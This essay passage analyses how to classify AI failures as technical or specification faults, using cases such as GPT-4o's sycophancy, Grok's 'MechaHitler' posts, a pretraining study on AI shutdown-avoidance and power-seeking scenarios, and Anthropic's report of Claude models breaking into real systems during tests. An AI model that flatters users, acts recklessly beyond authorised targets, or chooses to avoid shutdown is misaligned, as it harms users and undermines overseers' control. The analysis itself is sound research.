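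The last figure is so low partly because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender of the person to be drawn. For reused captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. Some amplification remains, but the generator was mostly copying.

This is less reassuring for users than for the system's developers, because a user who asks for an engineer still gets a picture of a man nine times out of ten. The generator learned what unlabelled engineers look like in its data, and its developers released it to people who write short prompts. Under Kenton and colleagues' broad definition, that is a specification problem.

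It also weakens the general case against mirroring. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that models typically exaggerate both their training data and the people who produced it, but each claim needs its own evidence. One study they cite in support, by Bianchi and colleagues, used real-world statistics as its baseline, according to Seshadri and colleagues.

### Outputs that return as data

A small exaggeration can grow if people and a system learn from each other. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with faces. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants said "sad" for 53%. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements said "sad" for 65% of new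 sets.

Other participants then did the task alongside the network, answering each set before they saw the network's answer. They said "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise.

Two further versions of the network show that a slight skew in noisy data can become a large one. When the labels were correct except for 3% that Glickman and Sharot had switched to "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random, with 53% "sad", the network classified every face as "sad". Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the network's best guess, like that of the program with the blurred photographs, was always the more common label.

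In another of their experiments, 85% of the financial managers that Stable Diffusion drew were white men, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. After seeing these images, participants more often picked white men as likely financial managers. In a task about moving dots, however, feedback from an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

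For the companion chatbot, a little algebra shows when feedback matters. Suppose that a share *c* of each night's training messages comes from the chatbot's own replies, and the rest from users, who are abusive 1% of the time. If the chatbot copies its data exactly, the rate stays at 1% however large its own share is, apart from chance. Now suppose that it sends 1.5 times as much abuse as its data contain. If *x* is the rate in the data, it settles where

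*x* = 0.01(1 − *c*) + 1.5*cx*, so *x* = 0.01(1 − *c*)/(1 − 1.5*c*).

When *c* is 20%, abuse rises to 1.14% of the data and 1.71% of the replies. When *c* is 60%, it rises to 4% and 6%. If *c* is two-thirds or more, the rate keeps growing until something else stops it. This feedback amplifies an existing exaggeration but doesn't create one if the system copies its data faithfully. The calculation assumes that users don't change, but Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that they might.

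### From the designer's ideal to the output

A pattern can change at several points between the world and the user, so it helps to measure it at each one. Buda and colleagues describe a chain from the real world through the training sample, the training program and the learned model to the output. Each distribution approximates the one before it, and the error can grow at each step. If the designers don't want the system to match the world, the chain can begin one step earlier, with their ideal.

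Whether a system has made an error depends on whether its output is compared with its training sample or with the world. Suppose a gender-recognition program was trained only on masculine-looking men and feminine-looking women. If it labels a feminine-looking man "female", it is wrong about the world but consistent with its sample, and the correct label, "male", would depart from that sample.

An invented example shows how to divide a gap among the links. The company wants half of the architects in the companion chatbot's stories to be women. In the example's world, 30% of architects are women. The company trains the chatbot on old novels, in which 25% of architects are women, and the model learns a 24% probability that an architect is a woman. The chatbot is designed to pick characters with the learned probabilities, but a mistake in the server's code applies a temperature of 0.5. This squares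 the odds of 24 to 76, so only 9% of the architects in the stories are women.

| Link | Share of women | Points lost | Part of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal to world | 50% to 30% | 20 | 49% |
| World to training sample | 30% to 25% | 5 | 12% |
| Training sample to learned model | 25% to 24% | 1 | 2% |
| Learned model to output | 24% to 9% | 15 | 37% |

The 20 points between the ideal and the world come from the specification. Better learning can't remove them, because a perfect copy of the world would still have 30% women. The 5 points from the novels also come from the specification, since the company chose the novels. The remaining 16 points are technical, because the model and the server departed from the design. This case is therefore 61% a specification failure and 39% a technical one, so either label alone would leave out a large part of the gap.

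The percentages depend on the ideal, which people disagree about. If the company had wanted its stories to match the real profession, the ideal would be 30%. The total gap would shrink to 21 points and the technical part would rise to 76%, even though the program and its stories were unchanged. The same problem arises with salaries in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected. In the occupations they could compare, American men earned a median of $7,592 more than women, but the median gap was zero in the profiles from three of the four models. A gap of zero is an error if the profiles should describe the labour market, but perhaps an improvement if they should not repeat its inequalities.

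Calling the excess technical also assumes that it didn't result from a design choice. If the company's engineers had chosen a temperature of 0.5 because it made the stories more coherent, the 15 points would be due to the specification. The same goes for a program that exaggerates because its designers rewarded accuracy, or a chatbot that repeats the greeting its raters slightly preferred. In the last two cases the objective causes the exaggeration, so a better learner would not remove it. Investigators therefore need to know the objective and the settings as well as the five distributions.

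The percentages also cannot be used to predict what a repair would achieve. Correcting only the server would raise the share of women from 9% to 24%, closing 15 points of the 41-point gap. Training on stories in which half of the architects were women, without changing the server, would close nearly the whole gap, because a temperature of 0.5 does not change an even split.

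## Whether the repair shows where the fault was

Engineers often locate a fault by what they changed to fix it. If a new cable brings the picture back, they conclude that the old cable was broken. One could likewise attribute a learning system's failure to its data or its code, depending on which the developers changed to end it. This would be convenient for outsiders, because companies announce repairs more readily than they publish what their models learned.

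### Google Translate and "Mordor"

In January 2016 Google's translation service began translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the land of the villain in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated the surname of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". According to the BBC's *Google translated Russia to 'Mordor' in 'automated' error*, the terms mirrored language that some Ukrainians had used since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Google said the errors had arisen automatically, in a service that looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents.

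Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, presents the case as an imaginary classroom argument among students named after Greek letters. Tau says that it was not a real error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Omega replies that the actual specification must have been to translate accurately, which Tau calls a marketing slogan. The teacher then asks what Google did about it. Alpha can imagine either removing the offending text from the dataset or changing the program that collects the data or the one that trains on it.

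Beta's classification depends on how Google fixed the translation. If the training data are one of the program's inputs and bad data caused the translation, nobody made an error in the program or its specification. If Google had to modify its algorithm, it had made a mistake in thinking through the specification. Epsilon finds it strange that classifying the behaviour requires knowing what Google did afterwards.

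Epsilon has a point. If two engineers had each prepared a repair, one to the data and one to the algorithm, and their manager tossed a coin to choose between them, then under Beta's rule the coin would decide whether there had been a mistake the week before. Beta could make a weaker claim that is more worth testing, that a repair is evidence of a fault that already existed. Similarly, if a patient recovers after taking a drug that works only against bacteria, the doctor has some evidence that the illness was bacterial.

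For Google Translate, even that evidence is missing. The BBC reported only that the bug appeared to have been fixed. RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'* left open whether the cause was a hack or a malfunction, and mentioned that the program had earlier translated "All-Ukrainian" as "All-Russian". That error is hard to see as a copy of Ukrainian wartime slang. Perhaps the program sometimes confused words that occur in similar sentences, in which case better learning might have removed "Mordor" too.

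Beta's rule also assumes that training data are an input and not part of the design. Beta soon doubts this and says the data may need a specification of their own. If the design specification includes the data, both of Alpha's repairs change the specification, so knowing which one Google chose would not change how the case is classified.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a more exact way to describe the choice between repairs. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three descriptions. The requirement *R* is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The environment assertion *E* is what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The specification *S* is what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world. Engineers should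 be able to show that

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that *R* follows from *E* and *S* without any further knowledge of the environment.

In one of Jackson's examples, a sensor switches on when a rising lift car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If *S* requires the machine to stop the motor when the sensor switches on, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

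Suppose the brake wears and the car rises another 12 inches instead. It stops 3.75 inches too high, although the machine did what *S* requires. A mechanic could replace the brake, which would make *E* true again. A programmer could change *S* so that the machine reverses the motor and lowers the car. The building's owner could weaken *R* and put up a sign telling people to mind the step. All three repairs restore the relation, but each suggests a different fault.

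*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) adds the program, *P*, and uses Jackson's scheme to separate badly derived requirements, badly derived specifications and badly implemented programs. In these terms, a technical failure occurs when *P* does not satisfy the specification, *S*. A specification failure occurs when *S* does not satisfy the requirements, *R*, in the environment where the machine works.

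*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) adapts the relation to learning systems in a framework called REAL. In this framework, *D* stands for the assumptions about the environment, and each failure counts as a counterexample to "*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*". Developers can then change the system while keeping the requirements, revise the requirements, or state more precisely the conditions in which the system should work.

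They tried this on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. A learned detector looks for pedestrians, and an ordinary program applies the brakes. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, and the researchers tried five repairs:

| Repair | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger detector | Model | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances |
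| Training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Data | Collisions in the failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Training on 50 examples of failures | Data | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Control program | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% |
| Stated limits on visibility and graded promises about braking | Requirements and assumptions | A narrower promise |

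The 8% is 2 collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Even so, two very different repairs ended most of the collisions. The success of the extra training suggests that the data were at fault, but cautious braking worked without any change to the detector, which suggests that the control program was at fault. An unsuccessful repair can also mislead. If the researchers had stopped after the 50 examples, they might have concluded that the data were not to blame.

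REAL mainly distinguishes changes to the system, *S*, from changes to the requirements, *R*, rather than technical failures from specification failures. *S* includes the training data, the learned model, the thresholds and the control program, so correcting a coding slip and replacing a bad objective are the same kind of repair, a change to the system under unchanged requirements. A company whose chatbot insults people could instead change *R* by declaring some rudeness acceptable, and the chatbot would then satisfy its requirements without behaving any better.

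Changing *D* can similarly excuse a failure. Bennaceur and colleagues count a failure only if it occurs in conditions that the system was supposed to handle, so a failure in moderate fog counts but one in extreme fog doesn't. Whether Tay failed by this rule depends on whether it was supposed to handle a troll campaign on Twitter, and a company that decides this after the event can excuse almost anything.

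### Two faults and one repair

Some computer scientists define a fault in terms of its repair. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) defines a part of a program as a fault if some replacement for it would make the program strictly more correct. Roughly, the new program must get right everything the old one did, and something more.

Its example is a short program that handles a list of numbers. Suppose the program should add up items 1 to *N*, but its loop counts from 0 to *N* − 1 and adds the item with that number each time. A programmer can make the loop count from 1 to *N*, or leave the loop alone and add the item one place further along. Either change makes the program correct, so the program has two faults by this definition. But after either repair, the other part is no longer a fault. Making both changes would break the program again, because it would add items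 2 to *N* + 1.

So even for a program of a few lines with an exact specification, a successful repair identifies a fault without showing that it is the only one. The definition also makes every fault relative to a specification, since "more correct" means nothing without one. A repair therefore can't show what the specification was, which limits its use in a dispute like the one between Tau and Omega, who disagree about the specification itself.

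### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several weighted reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The model was thus mirroring its users' approval, whereas the companion chatbot in the earlier examples mirrors their messages.

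The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that in combination they may have contributed to the flattery. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI made two repairs within days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced longer-term repairs, including giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and changing training methods.

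This looks like a specification failure. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and the company then built a reward that favoured it. The evidence for this is OpenAI's description of the reward, not the repair. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so it would have worked just as well if the cause had been a bug in the training code. OpenAI also changed the system prompt, but if that change showed the cause, the fault would lie in the prompt, which OpenAI's account doesn't blame.

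Some invented numbers show how several changes can share the blame. Suppose that training used to favour candid replies over flattering ones by 0.40 points. The new feedback signal reduces this lead by 0.20, the change to memory by 0.15 and the fresher data by 0.10. None of them is enough alone, but together they reduce it by 0.45, and flattery wins by 0.05. Undoing any one of the three changes would put candour back in front:

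| Change undone | Lead of candid replies |
|---|---|
| None | −0.05 |
| Fresher data | 0.05 |
| Memory | 0.10 |
| Feedback signal | 0.15 |

If OpenAI had removed only the fresher data, training would no longer have favoured flattery overall, and an observer who classified the failure by its repair would have blamed the data. But the feedback signal would still have pushed the model towards flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. If he is right, a repair that only lowers the signal's weight leaves part of the fault in place.

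### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally restored outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. They included directions to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response", and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. They also described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread.

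xAI says that it found the lines by "ablations", which means removing parts of a system and observing what changes. This is better evidence than an ordinary repair, because an investigator can remove one line at a time and keep everything else the same. However, the passages that Engadget quotes don't give the rate of extremist replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't judge how much each contributed.

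If the account is correct, Grok was a technical failure with respect to the design xAI meant to run. Petricek's dialogue includes a similar accident. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital reused a switch that had once activated outdated code, but failed to update one of its servers. When the firm turned the switch on, that server ran the old code, and Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. Nobody had chosen to have the reused switch run the old code, just as apparently nobody at xAI had chosen to bring the old instructions back.

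The model did much of what those instructions asked, though, including when it matched the tone of an extremist thread. If xAI had deliberately written the same lines that week, the replies could have been identical, but the failure would have been one of specification. The repair would still have been to delete the lines, and the two cases would differ only in how the lines got there.

xAI had in fact deliberately added a similar line. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, over the 4 July weekend it had told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* says that the company removed this line on the night of 8 July. xAI was by then taking other measures as well. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement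 that it was deleting posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

By the end of the week, xAI had removed a line it had chosen, which suggests a specification failure; removed lines it said it had not chosen, which suggests a technical failure; and added a filter, which suggests a missing safeguard. Musk offered another explanation, that Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate, which puts part of the blame on users.

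After the instructions were deleted, the same content still reached users another way. Within days, people who asked a new version, Grok 4, for its surname could get the answer "Hitler", because it searched the web and found the stories about "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts again, and the programmer Willison (2025) found that one new line instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The first repair had stopped Grok from echoing extremist threads but had not changed its tendency to repeat what it found about itself in its environment.

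### Changing only the training texts

Companies repair products in a hurry and change several things at once, but researchers can change only one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with texts about AI, to test whether a language model trained on texts about badly behaved AI systems learns to behave like them when addressed as an AI assistant. That would be an odd kind of mirroring, in which the model copies what people expect of it.

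They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed material about AI using a list of terms, which flagged 9.3% of the main training data, and filled the gap by repeating text from the rest. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

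The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue its own goals. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

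| Training texts | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect weak preferences more than bad ones. The documents about badly behaved AI also had no effect on the other scenarios. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, especially because the rate also fell to 6% where the model had no documents to learn from.

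The differences partly survived further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training on example conversations and preferences, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the models are small by current standards, the test doesn't involve real actions, and training was too expensive to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance.

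Since only the texts differed, the experiment shows that texts about AI can change this behaviour, much as moving the coin in a few training levels did in CoinRun. Removing all material about AI reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples reduced them by 36. The larger reduction doesn't prove that a lack of good examples was the original fault, just as relief from aspirin doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. Removal is better evidence of a cause, but the filter took out favourable and neutral discussion of AI along with the unfavourable, so even the 14 points can't all be attributed to stories of misbehaviour.

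One result counts against inferring the cause of a fault from its repair. After the further training, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A developer could therefore improve a model by adding bad examples and then training it further. If the repair showed where the fault was, the original fault would have been that the model had read too little about AI systems misbehaving.

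### What a filter leaves in place

Every one of the four answers to the original question has its own repair. Suppose that the company wants to cut the companion chatbot's abusive replies from 1% to 0.1%. These repairs would all let it claim success:

| Repair | Probability of abuse that the model learns | Abuse in the replies sent | What the repair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nine-tenths of the abusive messages before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | Wrong data, so a specification failure |
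| Add the penalty on abuse, with λ = 9.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Wrong objective, so a specification failure |
| Replace nine in ten abusive replies with a polite stock phrase | 1% | 0.1% | A missing safeguard, which many engineers would call a technical failure |
| Ban the users who send nine-tenths of the abuse | 0.1% | 0.1% | Bad users, so no fault in the system |
| Raise the permitted rate to 1% | 1% | 1% | An unrealistic requirement, so no failure |

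The output filter would reduce complaints by as much as a better objective, but only where the filter is in use. If another team builds a voice version on the same model and forgets to include the filter, 1% of its replies will be abusive, because the nightly training still rewards that rate. With the penalty in the objective, the voice version would send 0.1%. Investigators can therefore learn more by switching a safeguard off in a test than by noting that it worked. OpenAI's Sunday change to the system prompt was the same sort of repair as the filter, since it changed the instructions but not the trained model.

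The time and computing a repair takes often decide which one a company makes first. OpenAI could change a prompt in an evening, but restoring a model took a day. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of high-end Nvidia chip time, for models far smaller than commercial ones. Accident investigators in other industries face the same problem. *What you find is not always what you fix* contrasts the ideal of finding causes and then fixing them with practice, where other considerations also influence what investigators recommend.

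### Repairing in a fixed order

A stricter version of the criterion avoids some of these problems. Investigators could first bring the system into line with its design and change nothing else, rather than asking which repair the company made. If the failure then ends, it was technical; otherwise, the design was wrong or the system had both kinds of fault. This test follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on which repair was cheapest or which one a manager preferred.

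The companion chatbot was clearly wrongly specified, because it already matches its design and 1% of its messages are still abusive. The chatbot that wrote too few women architects had both a technical fault and a specification fault, since correcting its server would have closed only part of the gap. If OpenAI is right about what GPT-4o's rewards favoured, training the model more thoroughly on the same combination of rewards would have left the flattery in place or made it worse. That supports calling the flattery a specification failure.

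For Grok, investigators would remove the outdated instructions and keep the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added on purpose. If the extremist replies then stopped, the failure was technical. xAI may have run this comparison during its ablations, but its public fix removed both. The test also requires knowing which instructions belonged to the design, and outsiders can rely only on xAI's account of that.

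## Published behaviour rules and product law as standards of failure

Companies do not publish most of the facts needed to classify a failure, such as the objective and the training data. But some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and product law determines when a maker must pay for harm that its product causes. Outsiders can compare a system's behaviour with both standards, which also affect who has to act when the system goes wrong.

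### Rules that are separate from the objective

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, both of which describe intended behaviour in ordinary English. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec covers topics including conflicting instructions, honesty and style, and OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026. Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions.

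Published behaviour rules are attempts to write down the ideal specification. Developers may use them in training, but a model can still earn a high reward while breaking a published rule, so the rules are a separate standard from the training objective.

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot publishes the rule "never insult a user". A chatbot that is abusive in 1% of its replies breaks that rule, so the company should look at how it trained the chatbot. If the published rule is "match the user's tone", a chatbot that insults a rude user is following the rule, and the company should change the rule itself.

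A breach doesn't show what went wrong in training, though. The cause could be a specification failure, as with the companion chatbot and apparently GPT-4o's flattery, or a technical failure, as with a chatbot that learned to insult people even though its training data was clean.

Published rules can also settle whose wishes count. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a bot whose developer requires it to answer every message with a single haiku. A user asks it for three haiku to choose from. By the definition Chen and colleagues used for Codex, answering with one haiku would be misaligned with the user's intent. But the Model Spec ranks developers above users, so one haiku is the correct answer and three would breach the spec.

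### How often models follow the rules

Guo and Wolfe, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking gave each reply five scores from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a note on what the clause required. A reply complied if its median score was at least 6. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 84% and 87%.

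The conversations were ordinary and involved no tricks or hostile users, so a troll campaign might well produce lower scores. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial rule counts as much as an important one. The Model Spec had also changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so GPT-4o may have broken some rules that were written only after its training, and those breaches are not evidence of bad training.

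*SpecEval* (2025) covers 16 models from six developers. For its main scores, a company's own model judges replies against that company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. The rules were different, so the two averages can't show which company trains its models better. They may also be too high, because a model that misinterprets a rule when replying may misinterpret it the same way when judging.

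### When no reply can comply

A breach of the rules is evidence against the training only if the model could have complied. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model might have been unable to comply. They generated more than 410,000 requests, each of which set two values against each other. In one, someone with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%.

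Twelve models answered the requests, and each reply was rated from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The spread of the ratings measured how much the models disagreed. Three models from different companies then judged whether replies from the five OpenAI models in the group complied with the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges found none of the five models' replies compliant in 0.7% of cases where the five behaved much alike, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most.

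The reasoning is that if five models respond quite differently and all of them break the rules, there may be no acceptable reply. For example, some users ask for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. A model that answers may break a safety rule, and one that refuses may break the rule to assume the best about users.

Pairs of judges reached the same verdict in only 68% to 77% of cases. In one case, a parent planning to homeschool asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as a violation of the accuracy rule because it left out well-established science. If one judge's objection had been enough to fault a reply, the 9.7% figure would have been 49.4%. Much of the apparent misconduct in such tests may therefore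 result from vague rules.

Vague rules can also let a poor reply pass. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused. Some also suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others only refused, but the judges passed every reply. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap in the Model Spec, which doesn't distinguish the helpful refusals from the others.

Disagreement between models is indirect evidence of contradictions in a specification, because differences in training can also cause it. It also misses contradictions that every model resolves in the same way. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the August 2026 version of the text itself in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and had Claude Opus 5 search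 groups of related rules for contradictions. Two rules of equal rank counted as contradictory if both applied in some situation and no reply could satisfy both. Claude also had to explain why nothing else in the text resolved the conflict.

It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers stopped requiring proof, Claude reported 221, of which only three were real. In one of the five confirmed contradictions, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In a second contradiction, a user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery. Condemning slavery breaks a rule on creative writing, and not condemning it breaks a rule on human rights.

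At least one of the five cases seems doubtful. In it, a mother describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One rule lets the model be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and another forbids flattery. But the model doesn't have to be reassuring, so it can satisfy both rules by being honest, and the case doesn't seem to meet Xie and colleagues' own definition.

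The 405 rules contain only four or five contradictions, but a model that meets one must break a rule whatever it does, and further training can't help. Only the people who write the Model Spec can fix the contradictions. They responded positively to the report and began to discuss the cases.

Since companies write their own rules, they can improve compliance without improving their models. Chan warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to make rules vague, or to leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. If a company's only rule were as vague as "be appropriate", its models might never break it.

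### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and connected to the real internet.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It withdrew that reading in September and now thinks the models showed two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

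The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. If a false belief had caused the whole problem, correcting the belief should have ended it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

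Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. If the fault is whatever needed fixing to prevent the incidents, it was in the configuration. But isolating the tests would not have changed how the models were inclined to act. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

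The configuration was a technical failure because it departed from the tests' design. The instructions also had a gap, since they never stated which systems were off limits. The models' conduct is harder to classify. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Anthropic found no single root cause and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Meanwhile, the people who set up the tests and the people who train the models both have something to correct.

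### Defects in American product law

A company can rewrite its own rules but not product law. Many American courts hold makers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A California court's reason, quoted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, was that the costs of injuries should be "borne by the manufacturers that put such products on the market".

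The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. For design and warning defects, the omission must also have made the product not reasonably safe.

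These categories resemble some of the answers to the question about the companion chatbot:

| Answer | Nearest legal category | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Manufacturing defect | Software faults usually affect every copy |
| Specification failure | Design defect | The law requires a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative |
| The system worked and the fault lies outside it | Failure to warn, or no defect | The maker, not the user, has the duty to warn |
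| No settled answer | None | A court still has to decide the case |

Manufacturing defects typically affect single items, such as one bottle with weak glass, whereas a software fault usually reaches every user. Under the Restatement's wording, the outdated instructions that xAI says it accidentally restored to Grok could still be a departure from the intended design. A court might equally treat them as part of the design that users received. The choice would affect what an injured person had to prove, because a manufacturing defect claim doesn't require proof that a better design was possible.

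Under this test, a product's design is defective only if a practical alternative existed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the possibility that the usual analysis won't fit language models, since nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming. But an alternative design doesn't have to be a different line of code. The companion chatbot's company could have withheld every reply that the chatbot itself flagged as abusive, although this would also have blocked a few civil ones. A court could weigh that loss against the harm without knowing how the model produced any single insult. If no practical alternative had existed, the chatbot would still have been wrongly specified, but its design would not have been defective.

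The law also judges a design by its safety, not by the maker's intentions. If a company set out to build a chatbot that torments lonely people and succeeded, it would have no specification failure, but its product could still be defective.

Conversely, many specification failures cause no injury that product law covers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal case in New York about online gambling. The court dismissed the addiction claims because New York product liability law requires physical injury. Under that rule, Tay's insults could have violated every specification Microsoft wrote without giving their targets a product liability claim.

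### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, his mother alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot and that its design was dangerous. The company asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing that product liability law covers physical goods and not software, but the judge refused on 21 May 2025.

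Lawyers disagree about what that ruling settled. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq reports that the question remained open. The order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, matches neither account exactly. It treats the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

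At this point in a case, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The parties later settled, so nobody decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

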